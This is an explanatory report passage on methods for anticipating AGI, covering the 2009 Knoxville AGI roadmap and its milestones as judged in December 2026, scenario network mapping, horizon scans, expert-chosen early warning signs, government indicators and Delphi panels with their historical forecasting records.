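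Nobody knew how intelligence works, which the Foresight Institute's participant called the main problem. The participant said the group couldn't tell which parts of intelligence were essential, or whether intelligence rested on a few powerful principles or a huge jumble of tricks. Without a theory, people argued from their own projects. The organisers were no more neutral, since Goertzel presented it as an advantage in his email that he and Arel already had "well-fleshed out, thorough AGI designs".

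Goertzel and Arel had hoped for a sequence of steps towards AGI and were disappointed to get a set of goals in no particular order. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* that the organisers later compared AGI to a mountain peak with many ways up, where a climber at the bottom can't tell which is easiest.

A smaller group working from one design can draw a roadmap fairly easily. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed applying a single AGI architecture simultaneously to game characters, mobile robots, genomics, dialogue, theorem proving and program learning. They thought the plan could take a decade or less. By the end of that decade, in 2024, the leading dialogue systems were large language models, which came from a different line of research.

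### The milestones in December 2026

AI has clearly met the reading milestone on tests. Language models read far above primary-school level and can do the work of what the workshop called a "text critic", such as questioning an author's purpose or spotting misinformation. AI has nearly met the milestone for understanding stories and scenes. Current models describe films in words, and video generators turn written stories into clips, although the workshop set no standard for how faithful the retelling must be.

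Progress on video games is harder to judge. The milestone is for a system to learn games that its developers have never seen. Gruetzemacher and Paradice pointed in 2019 to systems that had mastered Atari games and StarCraft, but developers had trained those systems on the games they played. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect best score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 is much better evidence. But those puzzles have simple visuals and controls, and the workshop's upper range included three-dimensional games such as *Half-Life*.

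The school milestone has an academic part and a social part. Language models can do the academic work. The workshop allowed hidden staff to handle speech recognition and vision for the AI, so its lack of a body is no obstacle. But Adams and colleagues also wanted to survey the other students and measure whether the AI's presence affected how well they learned, which exam results don't measure. A student must also remember what happened last month, and long-term memory was one of GPT-5's weak points.

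The preschool tasks test both mental and physical skills. In one, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the AI must say where Sam thinks the ball is. Chatbots answer such questions easily in text. In another, a teacher bends a robot into a pose and the robot must later repeat it, which industrial arms have long done by replaying recorded positions. It is much harder for one robot to manage the blocks, the balls and the conversation in a preschool it has never visited.

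Nilsson's test is further off, because much paid work is manual. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a robotics review for the research group Epoch AI, found robots delivering food, moving goods and picking items in warehouses commercially. For most other jobs that involve handling or assembling objects, robots were still largely confined to the laboratory. No one had tried using a robot to connect the cables inside a PC case, and in the best attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a human drove all the screws.

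### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The coffee test has the clearest rules of the seven, and robots have demonstrated several parts of it. University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) describes a robotic arm that makes coffee in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*, the arm follows spoken or written instructions and finds a mug by working out how to open unfamiliar kinds of drawers. An arm alone can't come to the front door or carry the cup to another room. Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, can move around, and TechSpot describes it making an espresso, but in a demonstration kitchen.

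Unfamiliar homes are the main obstacle. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots could fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had not seen before, but that developers had hardly tested other chores in unfamiliar homes. No robot had attempted a complete recipe. Ten months later, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) described a company video, sped up fourfold, of a humanoid cooking a burger and cleaning up in one continuous take. This goes beyond what Rivière and Denain had found, but one filmed success doesn't show how often the robot fails or how it would do in someone else's kitchen.

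The same company already sends robots into strangers' homes. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes a San Francisco trial, open to 1,000 households, in which people can hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour. De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Present-Day Developments* in August that a person was still controlling the robot remotely when one resident tried the service. A remotely controlled robot would fail the coffee test, which is meant to show what the machine can do by itself.

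Long tasks also require very high reliability at each step. *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that a robot system Apple trained in 1,000 virtual homes succeeded 91% of the time in real homes new to it. If the coffee test had ten steps and a robot could do each one with that reliability, it would finish the test only 39% of the time.

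AI models can struggle to make coffee even when a person supplies the hands. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a person followed directions from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which made three mistakes it could not have recovered from without human help. The post estimates that the job would take an experienced person about seven minutes, so the model failed about once per 2.3 minutes of human work. At that rate, it would have a 50% chance of completing about 1.6 minutes of the job without failing. This figure is very rough because it comes from one trial, and newer models are stronger.

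None of these demonstrations meets the test's terms. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's blog post, quotes a median expert forecast of 2034 for a stricter version, in which a robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar places without a mistake. Gunz doesn't name the experts, so the forecast is weak evidence.

### The order in which abilities arrived

The coffee test is near the top of the grid, so the map fits its late arrival. The lower rows match events poorly. Piaget's first stage consists of skills such as reaching and grasping, and his last stage consists of deductive logic and reasoning about hypothetical events. Language models reached the last stage without a body, while robots in early 2026 were typically three to ten times slower than people and seldom coped with new objects. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still reported the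 folding of a single towel as news.

The reversal probably has a lot to do with data. An enormous amount of text existed before anyone trained a model on it, but nobody had recorded a comparable amount of arm and hand movement, so companies now pay people to produce it. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee.

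Deep learning's success favoured the researchers at Knoxville who wanted to begin with perception and movement, but it produced fluent language and inference before capable robot hands, the order the logic camp preferred. Neither camp had foreseen this combination. The decision to leave the competences unordered looks wise in hindsight. So does the workshop's advice to let projects replace vision or motor control with a simple stand-in, or even a person, so that work on higher abilities need not wait.

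Readers can still draw a false inference from the grid itself. If they treat height on the map as progress, they will assume that an AI that passes high-school exams can also stack blocks, as a child who passes them can. Someone planning for automation on that basis would have expected machines to threaten manual jobs before office jobs.

### Was the map a better guide than dates?

Gruetzemacher and Paradice called the 2009 map a "much better guide for AGI progress than forecasts". They meant forecasts from a survey of 21 people at an AGI conference in March 2009. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the median answers for when AI would pass a Turing test: a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts, which collects such forecasts, thinks the conference probably attracted optimists.

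The comparison was premature in 2019, because none of the survey's median dates had arrived and the map gave no dates to test. Gruetzemacher and Paradice counted about half of the map as arguably complete by adding up shares of the drawing, and video games alone made up 43.75% of it. They thought ignoring such figures would be as extreme as treating them as realistic measures of progress.

The map is more useful as a list of areas to watch. It includes games, reading and stories, which all saw rapid progress. But it has no scenario for writing software, and its list of quantitative skills includes only counting, arithmetic with small numbers, comparing and measuring. A reader in 2009 would have had little reason to expect programming and advanced mathematics to become two of AI's strongest subjects.

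*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that survey respondents disagreed about which would come first: the Turing test, third-grade schoolwork or Nobel-quality science. One expert suggested that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. That remark was a better forecast of language models than the map was. The map was a fair guide to where progress would come, but it didn't indicate when. The survey's written comments were at least as useful as either the map or the predicted dates.

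### Scenario network mapping

Gruetzemacher and Paradice blamed the missing route on the method, because a conventional roadmap has room for only one main path and each camp has to argue for its own. They proposed *scenario network mapping* instead, a technique that Dennis List introduced in 2005 for planning under great uncertainty. It produces a network in which arrows run from causes to effects, and routes can cross, merge or run side by side. A typical map contains 30 to 50 small scenarios, far more than a traditional exercise produces.

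The basic unit is an *event tree*. Participants write a development on a large sticky note in the middle of a sheet, with the things that must come before it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. They can break any item into smaller parts, each with its own causes and effects. This suits AGI because experts may be able to say something about a component even if they can't describe the whole.

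The version for AGI needs at least ten experts and preferably 15 to 20, because larger groups become slow and chaotic. They work through four sessions:

1. **The present (about three hours).** The group names the technologies that drive current AI and lists recent milestones for each. Members vote for the most important with stickers, draw event trees for the winners and join the trees with ribbon on a wall.
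2. **Paths to the future (about five hours).** The group lists different visions of how AGI might come about, then splits in two. A forward team starts from today's technology and works out what could follow. A backward team starts from the visions and works out what each would need. The facilitator merges duplicates, and small groups draw a tree for each technology.
3. **Connections (about five hours).** Members revise the trees, link them, vote again and cut the map down. They then look for gaps between the paths, and small groups fill them.
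4. **Milestones (about three hours).** After a last round of voting on the paths, members add a second layer showing the achievements that would mark progress along each one.

The half-day sessions can be spread over four weeks or packed into two days of about eight hours each. The forward and backward passes address the problem at Knoxville. A researcher who begins with logic and one who begins with robots can both put their routes on the wall, and the group can see which components they share.

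The voting is a weakness because it removes unpopular items to keep the map readable, and an unpopular route may be the right one. If the Knoxville group had used this method, it could easily have voted out the idea of reaching general abilities by training a network to predict text, since none of its seven scenarios suggested that approach. Organisers could reduce the risk by recording every path the group removes. The finished map, like the one from Knoxville, also lacks probabilities and dates. Later researchers have used similar causal graphs to choose early warning signs.

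By 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice had held only one development workshop, with early-career researchers, and had not tried the method at full scale with leading experts. Most participants found the workshop illuminating and valuable, which is a reason to run another but does not show that the maps are good. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommended more trial workshops and had not yet written a complete manual.

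### Three later roadmaps

Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni wrote their 2016 roadmap to machine intelligence themselves, which avoided the problem of consensus. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe it as the only proposal at the time to cover an AI's training from beginning to end. In the roadmap, a learner starts with no knowledge in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher sets tasks in language and rewards good behaviour. Later tasks should require the learner to combine old skills and get better at learning itself. The roadmap had no concrete proposals for the hardest parts, including long-term memory.

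The paper was right to make natural language the general way for people and machines to communicate, but wrong about how machines would learn it. Language models learned it mainly by predicting huge quantities of existing human text, with reward-based training afterwards. Long-term memory did turn out to be difficult.

The AI Roadmap Institute, an initiative of the Czech company GoodAI, set out to compare other people's roadmaps and develop a common language for measuring progress across research groups. GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute* divides the roadmaps into those about how to build general AI and those about how to keep people safe during and after its arrival. The institute also drew a flow chart of how a race to build AGI might unfold. Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought the chart might be the closest thing yet to the network they wanted, although it dealt more with the race than with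 the technology.

The *20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) was meant to set an agenda for public research funding. It came from workshops organised by the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman as chairs. Its three themes were integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction between people and machines, and self-aware learning. Conversational assistants fit under the second theme, so the roadmap anticipated part of what people now use language models for. However, none of the themes was specifically about training one very large model on text, the method that produced these assistants.

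Gruetzemacher and Paradice had already noted in 2019 that the newest language models could manage basic reading comprehension without any adjustment for the task. Giving this less attention is partly justified in a roadmap for public funders, because its purpose is to identify research that deserves support, and companies were already paying for language models. But the roadmap is still a poor guide to what those companies would achieve.

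### What the chip industry had

The semiconductor firms that drew up a shared roadmap in the 1990s agreed that progress meant more components on each chip at a lower cost per component, so a target for a given year meant the same thing to all of them.

The firms also depended on one another, because a new generation of chips requires new printing machines, materials and design software at about the same time, usually from different companies. A supplier would have no buyers if it were two years early and would hold up everyone else if it were two years late. Each firm could see from the roadmap when the others expected to be ready, which gave it a reason to keep to the plan. But the arrangement lasted only as long as the measure stayed meaningful. The industry ended the international version of the roadmap in 2016, by which time the sizes used to name new generations of chips no longer matched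 any actual dimension on them.

AGI researchers in 2009 had no such measure. Goertzel (2014) concluded in *Artificial General Intelligence* that it may be fairly easy to recognise human-level AGI once it exists, but that measures of partial progress "remain more controversial and problematic". The researchers also did not depend on each other's work. A team building a logic-based system lost nothing by ignoring a robotics milestone, and no funder or customer required anyone to follow the map.

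AI companies later found a measure closer to the chip industry's without holding a workshop. Around 2020, researchers showed that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power and data. Companies could then estimate how much a larger model would reduce this error before paying for it, and they planned their spending accordingly. The curve covers only text prediction, so companies can't use it to estimate when a robot will be able to make coffee in a stranger's home.

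## Horizon scans and expert-chosen early warning signs

Participants in a horizon scan have an easier task than the researchers who tried to draw a roadmap at Knoxville, because they only have to agree on which developments deserve attention, not on a goal or how to reach it. Conservation scientists have run such a scan every year since 2009, and biosecurity specialists run similar ones, so researchers can compare old lists with what happened later.

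### From 96 issues to 15

The organisers start by narrowing the subject. Wintle and colleagues describe a US Forest Service project whose trial run showed that "natural resources and the environment" was too broad, so the team settled on forests. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, an article about chemicals and waste, recommends a question with clear limits, such as how rising seas will affect chemical emissions from coastal landfills.

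Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the later steps as their panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers carried them out:

1. **Collecting.** The members consulted about 700 people. Each member then submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation within five to ten years, which made 96 in all.
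2. **Screening.** The organisers removed six issues about current shifts in funding and merged two pairs of duplicates, leaving 88.
3. **First scoring.** Members privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Because people tire, the organisers gave out the list in three different orders. They then turned the scores into ranks.
4. **Shortlisting.** The organisers kept 35 issues. They normally dropped any issue that more than 55% of members had heard of, but members could argue for keeping it.
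5. **Checking.** Each member researched four or five issues that someone else had submitted.
6. **Second scoring.** At a workshop in September 2025, members debated each issue and scored it again straight afterwards. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks became the published list.

With ranks, a member who gives everything high marks has no more influence than one who gives low marks. The anonymous re-scoring comes from Delphi panels. Wintle and colleagues add that organisers usually ask people who are not experts on an issue to check it, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions.

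Wintle and colleagues have noticed that members drift towards issues that are important but already well known, and the rule about familiarity counteracts this. The rule also means that the list does not rank issues by importance. The 2026 panel left out the cuts to science funding because they were already happening and widely discussed. A scan of AI under the same rules would now leave out chatbots.

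### Lists of species and automatic searches

Biosecurity specialists ask their panels the narrower question of which species not yet established in a region are likely to arrive and do harm. *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity* describes a scan for the European Union. Experts in five groups drew up separate lists and scored each species on how likely it was to arrive, establish itself and spread, and on how much damage it might do. They then cut the 329 species to 66 at a two-day workshop.

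A British panel had used a similar procedure in 2013 to reduce 591 species to 92. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* reports initial doubts that such a mixed group could agree. The panel did agree after vigorous debate, but the organisers found it essential to define terms such as "establishment" first. Reviewers can check lists of this kind fairly easily by seeing whether each species has arrived.

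Some agencies search continuously instead of once a year. In the Australian system that picked up the oyster virus, software collects news, research and social media posts containing words such as "outbreak" or "dead". Registered users promote reports that look important and demote junk, and the system may produce up to five intelligence briefs a week. Wintle and colleagues point out that most such searches depend on choosing the right keywords, so searchers need some idea of what they are looking for.

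### How earlier lists fared

In the most thorough check of a scan, *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of the 92 species on the British list had reached Great Britain by the end of 2022, and nine of those had established themselves. The panel's ranking worked very well at the top, where nine of the first ten species arrived. It was much less informative below that, where three of the next ten arrived, then four of the ten after those, and 15 of the remaining 62.

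The experts had good clues about which species would arrive. A listed species that had turned up in Britain before 2013 had a 52% chance of arriving in the following decade, compared with 23% for one that had not. A species was also more likely to arrive if more nearby countries already had it. People scanning for AGI have no such clues, because AGI has not arrived in any country.

The record of the global conservation scan is harder to interpret. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, reached the mixed verdict described earlier on the 2009 list. They reviewed the evidence on each issue, counted the scientific and news articles about it before and after 2009, and scored how much its importance had changed. They also surveyed 12 conservation organisations, which were more aware of the issues by 2018 than in 2010.

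Article counts measure attention, not importance, so relying on them alone can make relevant questions look like poor choices. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* looked back at a related exercise and identified questions that people considered highly relevant but that few review articles had tackled in the following decade. Many concerned freshwater ecosystems or whether conservation measures work.

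The conservationists' 2016 scan included artificial superintelligence as an issue. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues described it as having developed rapidly, citing AI that identifies species, processes images and sound, and makes maps. None of these useful tools is superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability. The panel deserves some credit for noticing early that AI would matter to conservation, but conservationists came to use a different kind of system from the one it named. A stricter reviewer might have marked the issue as not yet emerged.

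The same review covers only six issues from 2016, so it can't give a success rate. Another was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents it for at least 16 years. The lack of a fishing rush counts in the scan's favour if the warning helped bring about the agreement, but against it if the danger was never great. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can determine whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

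### Warning signs from a causal graph

A scan lists developments without showing whether one would lead to another. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed choosing warning signs by how much other progress depends on them. They called these signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air. Their method starts from one event that people want to anticipate, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and has three steps.

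The organisers first collect milestones from experts in several disciplines. They ask machine-learning researchers what their everyday methods can't do, rather than what human-level AI would require, since that lies outside most researchers' expertise. They ask psychologists which human abilities machines seem to lack. They turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, if researchers complain that a model forgets old skills when it learns new ones, the milestone is a model that keeps its old skills. Interviews suit this step, and a larger survey can check which milestones most experts accept.

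Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones to make a causal graph, much like the maps in scenario network mapping. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, but the group can choose a stricter meaning, such as that B is impossible without A. Members either draw their own graphs and merge them in a discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree.

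In the last step they look for points with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks. Suppose A has arrows to B, C and D, while E is the only way to reach F, which the final event requires. A is a warning sign because three lines of progress open up once AI reaches it. E has only one arrow, but it is also a warning sign because it is a bottleneck. The group decides how many arrows are enough. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low threshold because they think watching a few irrelevant signs is better than missing an important one.

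The number of arrows depends partly on how finely the experts divide the subject into milestones. If they split D into three smaller milestones, A goes from three arrows to five even though the technology hasn't changed. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that poorly understood milestones probably contain several smaller ones, and that later revisions could change which nodes stand out.

The first example of the method is voter manipulation. Organisers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back, and might learn that targets stop replying once they notice that they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map what a more convincing bot needs, and might pick sentiment analysis, the detection of opinion and emotion in text, as a warning sign. Convincing bots eventually came from general language models, which learned to recognise emotion among many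 other things. A regulator who watched sentiment analysis as a separate field could easily have missed their arrival.

### Three signs of high-level machine intelligence

The second illustration is about HLMI, which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that "performs at the level of an average human adult on key cognitive measures" needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts, including computer scientists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, about what kept the machine learning of the time from reaching that level. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the answers into milestones and drew the arrows themselves. One chain runs from handling abstract concepts to accounting for unobservable things, and then to reasoning about causes.

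They suggested three nodes as warning signs. They set no tests for them, so the verdicts in the table are judgements.

| Warning sign | What the AI can do | What should follow | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable binding and disentanglement | Represent things as separate parts that can fill different roles | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory | Reached, judging by results |
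| Flexible memory | Store, recognise and reuse knowledge | Continual learning, learning from changing data, revising old interpretations | Partly reached |
| Positing unobservables | Use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes | Largely reached |

Variable binding lets a reader of "Ann paid Bob" keep track of who paid whom and apply the same rule to any other two names. Language models write grammatical prose and prove new theorems, both among the abilities this sign was supposed to make possible. But their success doesn't establish that they represent the world in neat, separate parts. If they get the same results some other way, AI gained these abilities without reaching the milestone, and the arrows from the milestone to the abilities were wrong.

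The evidence that AI models can infer things they cannot observe is good but mostly indirect. Chatbots can work out where someone mistakenly thinks a ball is, and a model that describes a film often has to infer what the characters intend.

Memory is the clearest gap. Language models can use what they read earlier in a session, and developers let them save notes for later. However, long-term memory was one of GPT-5's weakest areas in 2025, and companies still mostly update a model's knowledge by training it further before release. Continual learning, the main ability that flexible memory was meant to enable, is therefore still incomplete.

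The two more advanced signs probably gave little warning. Language models improved at grammar, abstract concepts and reasoning about other people's beliefs over the same few years, as developers trained larger models on more text, whereas the graph shows these abilities as successive steps. Memory is now the most useful of the three signs to watch. But if Huang and Brockman were right that AGI had arrived by September 2026, it came before AI had fully reached this sign.

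None of this fairly tests the whole method, because only two people drew the graph, and the method's value is supposed to come from a varied group arguing over it. Cremer and Whittlestone called their map "far from definitive" and said only trials could show how accurate the method is.

### Indicators for governments

Governments have so far put more into testing advanced AI models than into horizon scanning for advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues want independent testing expanded, and they name the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that already do some of it. Tests can show what a model can do, but officials still need to decide which results should change their plans.

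In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues proposed a set of early warning indicators, which are an institute's advice and not an official watch list. The indicators include the length of task that AI agents can complete alone, scores on benchmarks whose questions stay private, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues also suggested rethinking plans if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

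Sarma and colleagues chose these triggers because either would undermine the assumptions behind forecasts of a distant AGI. They did not use a vote or a causal graph. For example, an AI that can do a month of an engineer's work unaided would be hard to reconcile with a forecast of AGI in the 2050s, so it would be a good reason to revisit that forecast.

Security officials would respond to new capabilities after asking whether these change the balance between, say, hackers and defenders, while employment officials could wait for effects on jobs and productivity. The triggers lead only to a review, so a government would still have to work out its response, preferably before a trigger is met.

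By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is well short of several weeks. The second trigger is harder to check because there is no agreed unit for counting research. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but writing code is only part of research.

The companies can measure this best, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share the figures, for fear of helping competitors or attracting regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should make developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of hardware, and should protect whistleblowers. It also argues that governments need to know when to intervene before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. By that standard, a trigger set at half of all AI research would probably go off too late. An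 earlier trigger would be harder to justify because, the paper concedes, nobody has a reliable way to translate benchmark scores into levels of risk.

### What the lists miss

Reviewers usually check whether the items on a list came true. A full test also counts what the list missed, as Peyton and colleagues did in their review of the British scan. Another 112 non-native species reached Britain over the same period. Most were probably harmless and so did not belong on the list, but a quick assessment found 24 that may do damage and 22 whose potential for harm was uncertain. If the 24 and all 31 listed arrivals count as harmful, the panel caught 31 of 55 harmful arrivals, or 56%. If the 22 uncertain species are harmful too, the figure falls to 40%.

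Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, raise the more basic objection that finding a listed species does not show that the list prevented any harm. People also look harder for species on a list, so they find more of them. Since experts often list species that are already invasive elsewhere, a correct prediction may add little to what was already known. Haubrock and colleagues want reviewers to compare the damage that occurred with the damage that would have occurred without a scan.

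The best evidence that horizon scans can help is the case of the yellow-legged hornet, which preys on pollinating insects. According to the GB Non-Native Species Secretariat (2025), the 2013 panel predicted its arrival, officials put it on an alert list and asked the public to report sightings, and the first one reached Britain in 2016. By the end of 2023, teams had destroyed 109 nests and the hornet had not established itself. The list probably helped, because officials built the alert system around it. But the hornet was already in nearby countries, so Britain might have prepared for it anyway, and the teams that destroyed the nests contributed at least as much as the panel.

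Experts can also share a blind spot. Peyton and colleagues suggest that the British panel may have missed some species because it had no specialist in that group of organisms. Specialists in horizon scanning have blind spots too. Wintle and colleagues wrote that computers "may never outperform humans at natural language understanding" and described progress in using AI to detect emerging issues as slow. Language models soon made that view look far too cautious.

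The usual remedy is to involve more kinds of people, so the conservation panel consults hundreds of outsiders, and Cremer and Whittlestone would invite psychologists and experts on animal minds. This works when somebody outside the panel already knows about the danger, but less well when nobody does. Peyton and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of invasive species worldwide had no earlier history of invasion, so even a perfectly informed panel could not have identified them from their record elsewhere.

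Another problem is that an early warning sign may come at almost the same time as the event. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their method assumes a delay between milestones and that reaching one could lead to very rapid progress on the next. They suggest adding time estimates to the arrows on their map, so that people can pick signs that leave time to prepare. Those estimates would be forecasts by the same experts, with the same weaknesses. A good map might even shorten the delay by showing researchers which problem to solve next. Cremer and Whittlestone take this risk seriously but think the benefits of public debate outweigh it.

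Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time, because yearly reviews would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Faster monitoring helps officials notice a sign sooner, but it doesn't lengthen the time between the sign and the event. British officials had three years between the panel's prediction and the first hornet. If AI went from a warning sign to AGI in six weeks, even officials who checked every day would have at most six weeks to act.

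## Delphi panels

Conservation scientists borrow one part of the Delphi method when they rescore their lists in private. In a full Delphi panel, experts work entirely through anonymous questionnaires and may never learn who else took part. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others at RAND developed the method in the early 1950s for military questions on which there was little data. In one early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five questionnaires they ranged from about 170 to 360. Nobody could tell whether the later answers were more accurate.

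### What happens in each round

A classical Delphi has five steps:

1. A facilitator recruits the panel, writes the questions and decides in advance when to stop.
2. Each expert answers alone, usually with a number or a date and a written reason.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary. It usually gives the median, the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and the arguments without their authors' names.
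4. The experts answer again. Those outside the middle range may have to explain why.
5. The panel repeats steps 3 and 4 until it meets the stopping rule.

Anonymity is meant to stop a famous professor's opinion from counting for more than a junior researcher's. It also lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The drawback is that members can't consider who made a claim when judging it. An engineer at an AI company may know from experience that a technique works, but an unsigned comment saying so does little to persuade the other members.

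Written reasons give panel members information they may lack. If one member gives a late date because of a chip shortage that the others haven't considered, they can learn about it from the reason but not from the date alone. Repeated rounds let members correct slips and misreadings, and some would improve their answers on a second look even without feedback.

Organisers need to set the stopping rule early because "consensus" has no agreed meaning. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* cites a review in which most Delphi studies had no formal test for consensus, although the researchers in most of them still judged whether the panel had reached it.

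Agreement by itself doesn't make a forecast more accurate. Suppose five experts expect a milestone in 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090. If each moves halfway towards the median, the range shrinks from 60 years to 30, but the median is still 2040. The median gets closer to the true date only if the right experts change their estimates. Suppose the true date is 2050, and a good argument persuades the three early forecasters to say 2045 while the other two keep their estimates. The median is then 2045, and its error falls from ten years to five.

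### What experiments have found

In the late 1960s, Dalkey had students answer almanac-style factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the group's estimates worse and anonymous feedback made them better.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments available by 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, a Delphi study of AI in intensive care, describes the method as better than comparable group techniques, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

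Such a count also doesn't measure the size of the gain, which may be small. In 2011 Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong compared Delphi with meetings and two other methods, using 227 people and ten factual questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy overall. Delphi matched the meetings on eight questions and was more accurate on two. It was also more accurate than the average of the members' earlier answers.

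Most of these experiments tested a simplified version of Delphi, often with students as participants and only a number as feedback. Experts have more to teach each other, so the experiments may understate what the method can do. But Delphi may help less with forecasting AGI than with almanac questions, whose answers someone in the group may half remember.

Fred Woudenberg concluded in a 1991 review that Delphi produces agreement mainly through pressure to conform. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi on teacher education and falsely told participants that the group had rated one item highly. Participants then raised their own ratings of it. Anonymity removes the pressure of a particular person's status, but participants can still feel pressure to agree with the majority.

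Seeing other panellists' reasons seems to help forecasters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some forecasters only the group's numbers, some the reasons as well, and some no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their changes tended to be improvements. An organiser who wants panellists to learn rather than conform should therefore spend most of their effort collecting and circulating arguments. If the range of forecasts narrows rapidly after numerical feedback, that is, if anything, a warning sign of conformity.

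### RAND's forecasts of 1964

Theodore Gordon and Helmer published RAND's best-known Delphi in 1964. About 80 experts sat on six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. They answered four questionnaires roughly two months apart, forecasting up to 50 years ahead.

The first questionnaire asked the experts to name developments they thought possible. They then estimated when each might happen, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening. In later rounds, experts who disagreed with the majority had to defend their answers, and everyone could reconsider after reading those defenses.

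The automation panel produced several forecasts about machine intelligence. The table gives some of its median dates, rounded except for the last.

| Development | Median forecast | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1970s | Rough systems by the 1970s, reliably grammatical ones in the late 2010s |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Mid-1980s | Research programs in the 1970s, wide public use in the 2020s |
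| Widespread robot services, including in the home | Late 1980s | Robot vacuum cleaners from the 2000s, general household robots still on trial |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | Mid-2020s |

Three of the four developments the panel predicted have happened, but decades later than it forecast. The prediction about IQ, which was about 35 years too early, is the closest to a forecast of AGI because the machine had to read the questions in English and handle diagrams. But a high IQ score is a much lower bar than matching people across most cognitive work, because an IQ test doesn't measure memory over months or the ability to hold a job.

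The panel also expected household robots slightly before the high-IQ machine. Readers of the Knoxville map could later make the same mistake. The space panel was also optimistic, expecting people to land on Mars in about 1985.

Four rounds of questionnaires couldn't correct these errors, because most of the experts shared them. A Delphi can spread one member's knowledge to the others, but in 1964 no one could have told the automation panel how much computing power and text a machine would need to learn a language.

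### Japan's national surveys

Japan's Science and Technology Agency carried out its first national Delphi survey in 1971, and the government has repeated it about every five years. The first survey asked several thousand experts, in two rounds, about more than 600 possible developments over the next 30 years or so. The experts judged how important each development was as well as when it would happen, because the results were meant to guide research policy.

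Officials have checked how many topics from past surveys came true, which hardly any other forecasting programme has done on this scale. About two decades after the first survey, they judged that roughly two thirds of its topics had come true at least in part, including fewer than a third that had come true in full. Checks on later surveys have found broadly similar proportions.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on counting forecasts that were realised only in part. RAND's forecast of automatic translation would count by that standard, because the US Air Force was using a rough Russian-to-English system by the early 1970s. This kind of check also tests whether something happened at all more than whether it happened on time, so a forecast could be marked as realised even if it led a planner to start training workers 15 years too soon.

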